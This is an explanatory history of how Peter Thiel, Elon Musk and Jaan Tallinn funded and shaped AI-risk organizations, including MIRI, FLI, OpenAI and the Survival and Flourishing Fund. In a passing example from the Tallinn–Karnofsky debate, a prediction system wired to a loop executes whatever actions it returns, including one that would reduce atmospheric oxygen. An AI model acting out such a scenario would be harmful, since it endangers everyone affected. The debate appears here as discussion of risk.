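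Yudkowsky then clarified that he had known he couldn't run the organization himself, and that the people he hoped would run it hadn't succeeded either. He said it lasted long enough to find Muehlhauser only because donors kept funding it, and gave enough that it could take a chance on keeping him before anyone knew he would become director. This is probably the best evidence that Thiel's money mattered, although Yudkowsky didn't name him. Thiel gave about a third of the institute's donations in 2010, the year before Muehlhauser arrived, and a donor who insisted on good management might have withdrawn after the theft. Thiel's patience helped make the reforms possible, but there is no sign that he asked for them.

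### The sale, the new name and the mathematics

Singularity University, a separate organization, announced in December 2012 that it had acquired the Summit. As part of the deal, the institute agreed to change its name so that people wouldn't confuse the two. MIRI's renaming notice (2013) also reported that researchers had said during market research that they could feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name. The new name therefore helped by distancing the institute from futurism, but the contract would have required a change anyway. A separate charity, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), took over the training in reasoning. MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) said the new website reflected a shift from "movement-building" to technical research.

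Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky gave their reasons for the move in an October 2013 discussion with Karnofsky, Dario Amodei and the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, which Open Philanthropy published in 2014 as *A conversation about MIRI strategy*. Yudkowsky said that nobody else seemed likely to solve the problem. Muehlhauser thought that technical work would attract more brilliant people than strategy papers did and would get more attention from academics. He also expected that some questions about strategy could be answered only once people tried to build something. Other groups, including CFAR and the Future of Humanity Institute, had meanwhile taken over much of the institute's former work. Muehlhauser wrote in a 2013 newsletter, *Greetings from The Executive Director*, that the institute had wanted to make the move "for roughly a decade".

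Neither of them gave a donor's wishes as a reason. They were talking to a possible future funder, so they might not have mentioned an earlier one's preferences. But their explanation makes sense without Thiel. In 2012 Muehlhauser had argued that serious research would need at least a few million dollars a year and enough capable people who cared about the problem, and that outreach would bring in both. Donations rose by about half between 2011 and 2012. That winter, according to the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), "several major donors" backed a matching drive for the research program, whereas Thiel had led the first drive seven years earlier.

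Newer donors probably helped with the timing, but they don't seem to have chosen the topic. In 2011, Tallinn's example of research he would like to see was "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it behaved unexpectedly. MIRI's main agenda in 2013 was about logic. The move to this work partly answered Karnofsky's complaint that the staff neglected their own theory, but he also expected the theory to be useless. Amodei and Steinhardt had doubts as well. Steinhardt wasn't sure that mathematicians had the right skills for the problem, or that safety had to be built in from the beginning.

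### An agent that must trust its successor

This work, which MIRI later called agent foundations, was mathematical research on how an ideal reasoning agent should decide, learn and modify itself. MIRI hoped to turn philosophical questions about AI into mathematical ones, as Claude Shannon had done for information (MIRI, 2013).

Imagine a robot that acts only when it can prove, using a fixed set of logical rules, that the action is safe. It wants to replace itself with a cleverer robot that follows the same policy and uses the same rules. It can't check all its successor's future actions one by one, because it can't foresee them. It needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves to be safe really is safe. Let S stand for "this action is safe", and let □S mean "the rules can prove S". The guarantee is then

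□S → S, for every action

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb published a proof that any system of rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove □S → S only if it can already prove S. So if the robot could prove the guarantee for every action, it could also prove that every action is safe, including one that blows up the building, and its proofs would be worthless. If its rules are sound, it can't prove the guarantee, so it can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. It could approve one with weaker rules, but each later successor would have to be weaker still.

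MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle. It matters for an AI that rewrites its own code, because each new version is in effect a successor. In the 2013 discussion, Yudkowsky described every such change as a potentially critical failure, since one error could alter the system's purpose from then on. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, which MIRI cited in its *2013 in Review* (2014) as an example of Friendly AI research, deals with this problem.

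Research like this needs time and people who are good at logic, but no laboratory, large computers or data. The first workshop, in November 2012, lasted eight days and had four participants, whom MIRI (2013) lists as Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, who both worked at Google. Academics could still notice the results. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented on a draft of the first one within hours of MIRI publishing it.

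### Did the style need a patron like Thiel?

Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, worked outside the universities before Thiel's first known gift, and MIRI continued to do so after Thiel's foundation stopped giving. This approach would have appealed to Thiel, who liked projects that established institutions avoided. His foundation also supported life extension and seasteading, the idea of founding independent communities at sea. The mathematics became the institute's main activity only at the very end of Thiel's support, after about seven years spent mostly on outreach.

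Thiel's money could still have sustained the institute's style of work. During that period, Yudkowsky spent a year almost entirely on Friendly AI research with Herreshoff. He needed a salary for that year, and few other funders would have paid it.

A later review shows how hard it was to fund MIRI's work in the usual way. In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked technical advisers and eight academics to assess some of MIRI's recent agent foundations results. One paper impressed its reviewer, but overall they found the work technically nontrivial and unimpressive. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000, partly because it wasn't confident in its own judgment and partly because it expected traditional funders to support this kind of research less than most other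 kinds. MIRI had predicted that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without longer discussions, whether or not it had made real progress. If that is true, a donor has to rely mostly on trust in the researchers.

Agent foundations therefore needed donors who would fund it without the approval of established experts. Thiel was one of them for several years, which is good reason to think that he helped this style of research survive, but not that he gave the institute the idea for it.

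### What Thiel thought he was paying for

Thiel gave his own account at the Oxford Union in January 2023. The blog post *Peter Thiel's second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023) transcribes the relevant passage. In about 2003, he said, people thought that AI was somewhat dangerous and that making it friendly would take hard work, but the story was still hopeful. He remembered the Singularity Institute as pushing "accelerationist utopian technology" with a little caution added. By 2015 its people no longer seemed to be in a hurry, and it had turned into "some kind of escapist Burning Man camp". He thought it had gone from transhumanist to "Luddite". As evidence, he read from an April 2022 post in which Yudkowsky wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve the alignment problem and should try to die with slightly more dignity. In a September 2025 lecture, Thiel named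 Yudkowsky as the kind of "Luddite" he feared, as Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer* reports.

Thiel's impression partly fits what the institute was doing when he arrived. Its name included the word "singularity", and it meant to build an AI itself. Soon afterwards it was running the Singularity Summit, a conference where Kurzweil spoke, and funding OpenCog. A donor who mostly saw the Summits could easily have formed the same impression.

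It fits the institute's writing much less well. In 2005 Yudkowsky wrote chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book Bostrom co-edited. From 2010 the institute's official purpose included improving the chances of "humanity surviving future technological advances". Karnofsky, who had read a very large share of its publications, understood it to hold that AGI would be catastrophic by default. In 2012 he publicly pointed out the tension with Thiel's views, so an attentive outsider could see the mismatch more than ten years before the Oxford speech.

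Thiel's earlier statements are harder to reconcile with his account. In a talk about his 2014 book *Zero to One*, someone asked whether he feared AI as much as Musk did. In his reply, quoted in *What Peter Thiel thinks about AI risk*, he compared the arrival of general AI to aliens landing, when the first question would be whether they were friendly. He thought it unlikely to happen soon, but he called AI probably the one worrying area of technology, because "I don't think we have a clue as to how to make it friendly". The institute had been arguing something close to this since 2001, so Thiel was repeating its main concern at about the time when he now says its people were becoming Luddites.

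Thiel's date for the change also looks too early. In October 2013 Yudkowsky still described MIRI's mission as solving the problem itself, possibly by building a Friendly AI, and he wasn't asking the rest of the field to stop. His public campaign to halt advanced AI development came in 2023. MIRI had certainly become less excited about the future by 2015, and Thiel may have noticed that in conversation before it was obvious in print. But "Luddite" describes Yudkowsky in 2023 much better than MIRI in 2015, and Thiel had the later Yudkowsky in mind when he spoke.

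### When the institute moved away from its donor

If Karnofsky guessed correctly that Thiel gave mainly because of the Summit, the institute sold its largest donor's favorite project in December 2012. It then took up research that would do nothing to speed up technology. An organization under Thiel's control would probably not have done either. Thiel also put $500,000 in 2012 into MetaMed, a medical research company co-founded by Michael Vassar, who had just stepped down as the institute's president. That was twice Thiel's largest known gift to the institute, so he may have been backing Vassar as much as the institute's ideas.

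Without yearly figures, outsiders can't tell whether Thiel was still giving in 2013 and 2014. Either he was and tolerated the new direction, or he had already stopped and the institute carried on without him, without going back to running conferences. Neither possibility suggests that he steered the institute, but there may not have been much conflict either. Judging by the *Zero to One* talk, Thiel shared the institute's worry at the time, even if he thought the danger was far off, and he may never have asked for anything the staff had to refuse.

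The institute may also have stayed close to futurism for longer than it wanted to because it expected Thiel to like that, and moved away once other people's donations made it safe. The timing would fit, since donations were growing and coming from more people just before the sale, but Muehlhauser's explanation, that the institute first needed money and people, accounts for the same delay. Letters or board minutes from 2006 to 2012 that discussed how Thiel would react would be good evidence that the institute delayed because of him.

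## What did Elon Musk's ten million dollars change?

Musk's gift to FLI is easier to study than Thiel's gifts to the Singularity Institute because FLI published a list of the awards. Open Philanthropy, which also contributed money, described the program and its conditions in detail in 2015 and 2017. These records help distinguish Musk's own decisions from those other people made about how to use his money.

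### From a private conference to 37 grants

The program grew out of a conference that FLI held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015, and Tallinn paid for all of it. The 79 participants included AI researchers from universities and companies, along with experts in economics, law and ethics. Journalists couldn't attend, and nobody could share a participant's remarks without permission, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015).

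The conference produced an open letter and a longer list of research priorities. The letter called for research on making AI "robust and beneficial", meaning that AI systems should do what people want. Its signatories included the founders of DeepMind and research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. It had more than 8,600 signatures by the end of the year, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016).

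Musk attended the conference, and on 15 January he announced that he was giving FLI $10 million. He said he agreed with the leading AI researchers who were calling safety important (Siegel, 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*). He had been warning about AI since at least August 2014 and was already an adviser to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so the letter can't have started his concern. But it may have convinced him that there were respectable researchers to fund.

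FLI then called for proposals. About 300 applicants asked for a total of $105 million, but only $6 million of Musk's gift was available for the first round. Outside experts reviewed the proposals in two stages, and in late June a panel chose which to fund. Open Philanthropy, then a project of GiveWell, had already concluded by May that FLI would have to turn down good proposals. It added $1,186,000, about a sixth of the combined budget, as GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains. On 1 July, FLI announced grants of about $7 million to 37 projects.

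FLI planned to spend the remaining $4 million of Musk's pledge on whichever areas turned out to be most promising. In July 2018 it awarded $2 million to ten projects on the safety of artificial general intelligence, after 181 teams had asked for a total of $47 million. In *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*, Conn (2018) describes both this round and the earlier one as part of the original pledge. Together they account for up to $8 million of it, but Conn doesn't explain what happened to the other $2 million.

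### What the first round paid for

The table groups the 37 awards listed in FLI's 2015 report by subject. Some projects could reasonably go in a different row.

| Type of work | Grants | Total | Largest grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning, verification and robustness | 14 | $2,143,544 | Percy Liang, Stanford: $255,160 |
| Human values, ethics and oversight | 9 | $1,663,339 | Stuart Russell, Berkeley: $342,727 |
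| Strategy and forecasting | 5 | $1,793,930 | Nick Bostrom, Oxford: $1,500,000 |
| Economics, law and professional ethics | 4 | $518,292 | Michael Wellman, Michigan: $200,000 |
| Conferences and training | 4 | $448,807 | Wendell Wallach, Yale: $180,000 |
| Autonomous weapons | 1 | $136,918 | Heather Roff, Denver: $136,918 |
| All grants | 37 | $6,704,830 | |

These are the amounts the panel recommended. FLI's report gives the total as $7.1 million, but its later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million. Some projects may have received less than the panel recommended, but that wouldn't explain the higher figure.

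Technical research makes up the first two rows and about 57 percent of the money. In the first row, Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University received $200,000 to work on what he called "unknown unknowns", situations that an AI system's designers never anticipated. He wanted a system to detect these situations, act cautiously and ask a person for help.

The second row includes attempts to teach AI what people want. One method is to have the system infer people's preferences from their choices. But a system that assumes people always choose what is best for them will conclude that a procrastinator wants to miss deadlines. Owain Evans of Oxford received $227,212 to develop methods that allow for such mistakes. Paul Christiano, who had attended MIRI's first workshop, received $50,000 for a different idea, in which the system would do what a human overseer would have told it to do, without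 having to ask each time. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* summarizes these projects.

The largest award by far was $1.5 million for a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre on AI strategy and policy, led by Bostrom. In *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), the University of Oxford said it expected the grant, worth about £1 million, to make the Future of Humanity Institute the world's largest research institute in its area.

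MIRI received $250,000 for research on aligning superintelligent systems with human interests. Spread over three years, this would have been about $83,000 a year, or 7 percent of its 2014 revenue. MIRI also received $49,310 for AI Impacts, a forecasting project run by Katja Grace. Grace (2015) wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* that this grant, combined with a smaller one from the Future of Humanity Institute, was enough for one part-time researcher until September 2016.

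The Oxford–Cambridge centre, MIRI, the Center for Applied Rationality and its summer program together received about $2 million, or 30 percent of the total. Most of the rest went to university researchers. GiveWell considered the call for proposals the first to explicitly seek mainstream academic work on AI safety, so Musk's money gave academics a new way into the subject.

### How much say did Musk have?

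Musk doesn't seem to have chosen the topics. The research priorities came out of the conference, which ended about ten days before he announced his gift. A page from the Future of Humanity Institute (2015) credits one of its own researchers as an organizer of the conference and author of the technical agenda. Musk could have made suggestions in Puerto Rico, and the privacy rules would have kept them out of the record. But the finished program covered topics from software verification to liability law, which seems too broad a range to reflect one donor's interests.

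The conditions on the money mainly affected the projects' schedules. FLI had to spend the $6 million at a rate of $2 million a year for three years. If it spent $1.8 million a year on three-year projects and $200,000 on a one-year project, it would use its full $2 million in the first year but leave $200,000 unspent in each of the next two.

To avoid this, Open Philanthropy's Howie Lempel asked some applicants to spread their work over a longer period, and many agreed. He helped with the budgets of about ten projects. FLI also had to pay for multi-year projects through a series of one-year grants, which made it harder for researchers to plan and hire, according to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017).

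The requirement to spend the money on research grants probably had a larger effect on FLI itself. FLI was less than a year old and relied almost entirely on volunteers. It spent $2.9 million in 2015, most of it on the grants and only 3 percent on outreach. It had too little other money to get around the restriction by moving funds between activities. If Musk had let it spend the $10 million freely, it might have hired staff or campaigned much more. In that sense he steered FLI into grantmaking, though FLI seems to have wanted the role.

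Neither of Open Philanthropy's accounts mentions Musk helping to choose the winners. FLI's staff reviewed both accounts before publication, so the accounts aren't fully independent, but in them Open Philanthropy openly describes its own influence. Dario Amodei, one of its technical advisers, joined the review panel and argued for 11 proposals in the first stage. Ten advanced, probably because of him, and four of those received grants. Open Philanthropy, which provided a sixth of the money, therefore had more documented influence over individual awards than Musk, who provided the rest.

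FLI and people close to it may have had more influence than either donor. Russell and Francesca Rossi, both members of FLI's scientific advisory board, received the two largest grants apart from the one to the Oxford–Cambridge centre. Daniel Dewey, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, helped run a competition whose biggest award went to his institute. GiveWell also disclosed many personal ties. For example, MIRI's executive director shared a house with two GiveWell analysts.

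These connections don't show that anyone chose weak projects. Russell had co-written a standard AI textbook, Rossi was president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, and so few people worked on AI safety that some overlap was hard to avoid. GiveWell thought the panel had judged proposals on quality, without unduly favouring mainstream academics or the existing safety field. Still, Musk's money mostly went to people who already knew what they wanted to study, and it let them bring in others on terms they had largely set.

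### New research or new labels?

Many of the winners were established computer scientists, and a professor who already works on checking software can honestly describe that work as AI safety research. Judging the grant's effect therefore requires knowing what the professor would have done without it.

Open Philanthropy tried to assess what the money had changed in 2017, a year and a half into the projects, though it had little confidence in its judgments because it hadn't studied the projects in depth. It thought four projects were especially likely to help the field grow. Another nine looked promising and probably wouldn't have happened without the program. But it suspected that some of the six policy and strategy projects would have gone ahead anyway, and that eight grants had gone to people in effective altruism who might well have done similar work without the money. It had also become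 more worried about researchers who presented their existing work as AI safety.

The grants were probably too small to change many careers. Some of the three-year projects had budgets averaging about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would have expected one graduate student to cost. FLI had told finalists that requests under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew between the two stages. GiveWell suspected that this was partly why so little of the funded work was on deep learning, which trains large neural networks and has driven most of the progress in AI since. Only one of the 37 project titles mentions a deep network.

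The recipients' statements from 2015 are enthusiastic, but they appeared in FLI's press release. Rossi said the program filled a gap in international funding, and Dietterich said his grant would launch work on unknown unknowns (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). Researchers who have just won a grant are unlikely to say they would have done the work without it.

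Researchers' later choices are better evidence of what the money changed. Stefano Ermon of Stanford won $250,000 in 2015 to make probabilistic reasoning more reliable, a standard topic in computer science. In 2018 he won another $100,000 for a project on value alignment. The first grant may have drawn him further into the subject, or he may have adapted his proposal to the second call, which asked specifically about general AI.

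By April 2017, FLI had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers from the program and 87 workshops that grantees had organized or joined. The program may have influenced other funders too. Russell persuaded the US National Science Foundation to include similar language in one of its calls for proposals, after an official contacted him partly because of FLI's open letter. Open Philanthropy thought a US military research program on explainable AI might also be connected, but it had no specific evidence.

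Karnofsky's change of mind could be the most valuable result. In 2012 he advised donors not to support the Singularity Institute, but by March 2015 Open Philanthropy had made AI risk a priority. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an article on philanthropy, partly credits FLI with winning him over and links this to Open Philanthropy's later support for Russell's new research centre. FLI hadn't awarded any of Musk's money by March, so the conference and the letter are more likely causes than the grants. If so, the most useful early money was Tallinn's payment for the conference, although a $10 million pledge would also have made the subject harder to ignore.

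### Killer robots in the headlines

In October 2014, Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". Three months later, many journalists covered his gift in similar terms. The headlines included socalTECH's *SpaceX's Elon Musk Puts Up $10M To Fend Off Killer Robot Armies* (2015) and Engadget's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI from going full Skynet*, a reference to the computer network that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015) began by saying he had donated the money to help save the world, "or so he thinks".

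Musk himself joked about the gift when he announced it, writing, "It's all fun & games until someone loses an I". Jalopnik's *Elon Musk Just Donated $10 Million To Keep Robots From Murdering You* (2015) used the line as its punchline.

FLI had tried to sound more sober, with a conference closed to journalists and a letter about robust and beneficial systems. When it announced the grants in July, *Terminator Genisys* was opening in cinemas. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, said the trouble with the Terminator scenario was that it distracted people from the real problems, not that it would happen. At least some reporters got the message. Fortune (2015) told readers that the disasters Musk had in mind weren't the typical Hollywood kind.

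That same month, FLI worked with Russell and the AI researcher Toby Walsh on an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. By the end of the year it had more than 22,000 signatures, including over 3,000 from AI and robotics researchers. An autonomous weapon can kill people while doing what its owner intended, and it needn't be especially intelligent. FLI's other concern was that a very capable system might pursue goals nobody had intended. Casual readers could easily have confused the two, since the same organization was warning about both and both involved dangerous machines.

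Musk's money mostly paid for computer science, though someone who followed FLI through the news could reasonably have thought he was paying people to stop killer robots. The weapons letter attracted more than twice as many signatures as the one on beneficial AI, but only one of the 37 grants, worth about 2 percent of the money, was for work on weapons.

It's hard to know how much of this was Musk's doing. Headline writers had used science fiction to explain AI long before he got involved, and Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates were issuing their own warnings. In late 2017 FLI released its own frightening video about autonomous weapons, *Slaughterbots*, which it estimated had received 70 million views by the end of 2018. Musk probably brought FLI far more coverage than a little-known donor would have, and his talk of demons made lurid stories easier to write.

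The coverage doesn't seem to have done lasting damage. GiveWell had worried that FLI was handling so much press attention without a publicity professional, but it was pleased with how things went. It also saw some risk that attention to the field would lead to badly designed regulation, though it expected serious research to make that less likely. By 2017, Open Philanthropy thought popular articles had become somewhat more accurate about AI safety and more sympathetic to the people worried about it. It wasn't sure how large the change was or whether the grants had helped.

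### Why Musk's money moved to OpenAI

Before the end of 2015, Musk co-founded OpenAI, a nonprofit laboratory that would build advanced AI itself. He gave it about $38 million in its first years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). That is nearly five times the $8 million accounted for by FLI's two grant rounds.

Grants to universities could fund safety research, but they gave Musk no control over the companies building AI. As a co-founder of OpenAI, he could hope to influence what it built and how it used the results. Thiel had made a similar choice with DeepMind, although as an investor rather than a donor. Open Philanthropy later funded OpenAI too, with a $30 million grant that was about 25 times what it had added to FLI's first round.

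With OpenAI, one of the field's best-known supporters had started the kind of project that MIRI worried about. A donor could take the nonprofits' warnings seriously and still decide that the best response was to build the technology. OpenAI also attracted people the nonprofits valued, including Christiano, one of FLI's grantees, and Amodei, one of its reviewers. The nonprofits became less central to the field, but safety researchers inside a leading laboratory could test their ideas on its newest systems and perhaps influence its decisions.

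FLI's grant program continued after Musk's attention moved elsewhere because his pledge was large and spread over several years. Legum (2026) reports in *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* that Musk left OpenAI in February 2018, citing a conflict with Tesla's own work on AI. Five months later, FLI announced its second round of grants, still using money from Musk's 2015 pledge.

Musk had less success in holding OpenAI to its original purpose. It created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and he eventually sued, alleging that its leaders "stole a charity". OpenAI replied that he was trying to hurt a competitor of xAI, the company he founded in 2023. On 18 May 2026 a jury found that he had waited too long to sue, and the judge dismissed his claims. He said he would appeal, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. The verdict rested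 on the filing deadline, so it didn't settle whether OpenAI had misused his donations.

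## Did Jaan Tallinn, who gave longer and more quietly, have more influence?

Tallinn began giving to the Singularity Institute about five years after Thiel did and four years before Musk gave to FLI. He was still funding AI risk organizations in 2026. He is much less famous than either man, but Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, wrote that Tallinn had arguably done more about the danger from AI than any other technology investor.

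Kahn traces Tallinn's concern to his early investment in DeepMind. But Tallinn said in 2011 that the Singularity Institute first brought the problem to his attention, so it shaped his thinking before he had any influence over it. The institute was also near the centre of the small circle where he found collaborators. In *jaan tallinn's 2024 philanthropy overview*, Tallinn (2025) recalled that almost everyone who knew anything about AI safety was then in the Bay Area, apart from a few people at the Future of Humanity Institute.

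### The argument with Karnofsky

In February 2011, Karnofsky told the institute's staff that a conversation with Tallinn might move him toward changing his mind about it. The two spoke that May, with Dario Amodei also on the call, and then exchanged emails until late June. They published the whole discussion as *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Tallinn was defending an organization he had helped fund the previous winter by matching donations.

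He didn't claim to know its research well. He thought its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem, and he said it seemed to have enough money for what it was already doing. He wanted it to start building safety tools, which he considered more valuable than raising awareness, and to work out how more money could speed up the search for answers.

Tallinn put the chance of humanity dying in an AI disaster "in double digits" and gave at least a 10 percent chance that someone would build AGI within 20 years. He compared the situation to having a terminal disease, where a patient doesn't wait for the ideal moment to look for a cure or insist that the research also produce something to sell.

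Karnofsky thought this was like trying to design Facebook before the internet existed. He expected that by the time anyone could build AGI, people working with narrower AI systems would probably have made the institute's work irrelevant. Amodei had a more basic doubt, suspecting that the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI might not apply at all to what actually happened, and that attempts to prevent a disaster might cause it.

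Karnofsky also tried out the Google Maps comparison that he later used in his 2012 critique. He described a system that becomes extremely good at prediction without rewriting its own code, and Tallinn admitted that he hadn't considered this. The next day Tallinn replied that such a system would be unstable, because anyone could connect it to a simple program that repeatedly queried it for actions and carried them out. One query might be which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that the system would be dangerous, but mainly because of its user, and he said a greedy or malicious user wouldn't bother with the institute's safety research anyway.

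In the end Tallinn reduced the disagreement to a question of probability. He thought Karnofsky's position required that the first AGI be a tool of this kind, that it have no harmful side effects, and that nobody use it to create a different kind of AGI. If these conditions were independent and each had even odds, the chance of all three holding would be about 12 percent. Tallinn put it below 10 percent, and probably below 1 percent after considering other evidence.

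Karnofsky said this wasn't exactly his position, since he thought narrower AI would most likely overtake the institute's work first. He concluded, in remarks quoted in *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn* (2011), a LessWrong discussion, that they disagreed mostly about philosophy and how people would behave rather than computer science.

Tallinn is more likely than Thiel to have caused the institute's move from outreach to research in 2013, because he preferred developing tools to raising awareness. He had also spoken approvingly of its work on decision theory as one of the tools a self-modifying AI would need. But there is no sign that he made the move a condition of his support, and he was probably helping to pay for a change the staff had long wanted.

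### Two new organizations in two Cambridges

In 2011 Tallinn knew of only two to five research groups that he considered safety-conscious, depending on how he counted. He thought the world needed many more, using different methods. Within three years he had helped found two, one in Cambridge, England, and one in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

Tallinn co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with Huw Price and Martin Rees, one of Britain's best-known scientists. Price and Rees gave the centre the academic reputation that the Singularity Institute lacked, and they could present extinction as a respectable subject to people who would have ignored a group with "singularity" in its name.

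Being based at a university probably changed the work too. Academics need publications that other academics recognize, which makes it harder for them to spend years on a private theory or to recruit people through fan fiction. They also have a career to return to if one donor loses interest. A donor who pays a university can choose the subject, but he usually can't hire or dismiss the researchers himself. Tallinn may therefore have made the field more respectable by accepting less control over it.

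There are some signs that this approach worked. Musk was already advising the Cambridge centre when he gave to FLI, and the largest award from that gift was for a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre. But Bostrom led that project, and his Oxford institute had already shown that a university could host this kind of work.

Tallinn's part in FLI was easier to see. He co-founded it and paid for the Puerto Rico conference, so his money helped create the occasion for Musk's much larger gift. This may have been his most influential spending in those years.

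### How the S-process divides the money

Tallinn now gives most of his money with the help of other people's judgments. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process". First, recommenders read and discuss the applications. In 2025 there were twelve recommenders, according to SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

Recommenders estimate how much good each applicant would do with each additional dollar. In a 2021 round, they set the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how the value declined in between. Tallinn makes similar estimates of the value of letting each recommender direct more money. An algorithm then simulates the recommenders taking turns allocating money. In the 2021 simulation, recommenders gave $1,000 per turn to whichever applicant they thought could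 make the best use of it at that point.

Suppose Tallinn has $120,000 to give to three applicants and has two recommenders, Ana and Ben. To keep the example short, they give out the money $20,000 at a time and rate the value of each $20,000 from 0 to 10.

| Applicant | Recommender | First $20,000 | Second $20,000 | Third $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic lab | Ana | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Logic lab | Ben | 1 | 0 | 0 |
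| Policy group | Ana | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Policy group | Ben | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Biosecurity group | Ana | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Biosecurity group | Ben | 8 | 5 | 2 |

Tallinn trusts them equally, so each directs $60,000. Ana gives her first $20,000 to the logic lab, which she rates at 10, and Ben gives his to the policy group, which he rates at 9. Ana then gives the lab its second $20,000. Ben switches to the biosecurity group, because he rates its first $20,000 at 8 and the policy group's second at only 6.

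On her last turn, Ana rates another $20,000 for the lab at 4. The policy group already has Ben's money, but she rates its second $20,000 at 5, so she gives to it instead. Ben gives the biosecurity group its second $20,000. All three applicants end up with $40,000.

An applicant can succeed with one enthusiastic supporter, so the lab does as well as the others even though Ben thinks it is almost worthless. SFF partly offsets this with a simulated recommender that averages everybody's ratings, which helps applicants with broader support.

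Now suppose Tallinn trusts Ana more and lets her direct $80,000, leaving Ben with $40,000. The lab's total rises to $60,000 and the biosecurity group's falls to $20,000. Tallinn has moved money from the biosecurity group to the lab without expressing an opinion about either.

### What Tallinn still decides

Tallinn's influence begins with choosing the recommenders. In the 2021 round, he picked candidates partly for their variety of views and left some of the final selection to chance. He was also available to answer questions about the round's goals. The recommender with the most money to direct in that round had about twice as much as the one with the least.

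Many recommenders come from circles Tallinn already knows. Nathan Labenz, one of the 2025 recommenders, interviewed him on stage in *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018* and said they had first met eight years earlier, when Tallinn spoke at a Singularity Summit. In the 2021 round, groups that openly identified with effective altruism received most of the money, although SFF has no formal connection to the movement.

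Tallinn could also make final adjustments to SFF's 2025 grants and decline to complete any that were too difficult or time-consuming to arrange. He gave written guidance on his priorities for the 2026 round. He or an SFF adviser also chooses the "speculators", who approve early grants that guarantee an applicant a full review. SFF says more than 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one of these early grants.

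Recommenders still have real freedom. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) describes serving as a recommender three times. He gave low priority to training programmes because he expected other recommenders to support them, and favoured groups that influence AI policy or do unusual technical research, including agent foundations. He also warned that he didn't have time to investigate every promising application seriously. A recommender with little time will probably find it easier to trust groups he already knows, so delegation doesn't necessarily help outsiders.

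SFF's recommended funding for MIRI rose about 30-fold, from $54,000 in 2024 to $1,607,000 in 2025, even though SFF's main donor stayed the same. Three recommenders assigned to projects about freedom, including Mowshowitz, recommended nearly all of the 2025 amount. Mowshowitz was also a recommender in 2024, so his views alone can't explain the increase, and MIRI may have needed more money. MIRI could collect $1,392,000 of the 2025 total only if it raised matching funds elsewhere.

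Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, were also recommenders in 2025. Under the 2021 rules, recommenders with a conflict of interest could answer questions about an organization but couldn't fund it. Those rules prevent the most obvious favouritism, but colleagues may still find it awkward to reject one another's projects.

### How much he gives, and to whom

The following totals come from the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, which copied them from SFF's home page in February 2026. They include some money from other donors.

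| Year | Gifts and grants organized by SFF |
|---|---|
| 2019 | $2 million |
| 2020 | $5 million |
| 2021 | $20 million |
| 2022 | $16 million |
| 2023 | $33 million |
| 2024 | $41 million |
| 2025 | $35 million |

The S-process accounts for only part of this. Its two 2024 rounds distributed about $24 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. Some of the remaining $17 million probably came from the fund's Initiative Committee, which started that year and makes grants without waiting for applications.

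Tallinn's own reported total for 2024 was higher still, at $51 million in grants plus $2 million for administration and software. He had committed to give at least the value of 20,000 ether, a cryptocurrency, at its lowest price that year, which came to $42 million. His 2024 giving completed a five-year pledge, but he continued giving and promised at least $10 million for SFF's 2025 round.

SFF recommended $34.33 million in that round. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, received the largest recommendation, about $2 million. Others included $1.5 million for SecureDNA, which screens orders for dangerous genetic material, $783,000 for a centre that supports AI journalism, and $170,000 for a laboratory at Cornell University that studies responsible AI. The recommendations covered a much wider range of work than the Singularity Institute did, though most of the money still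 went to work on AI.

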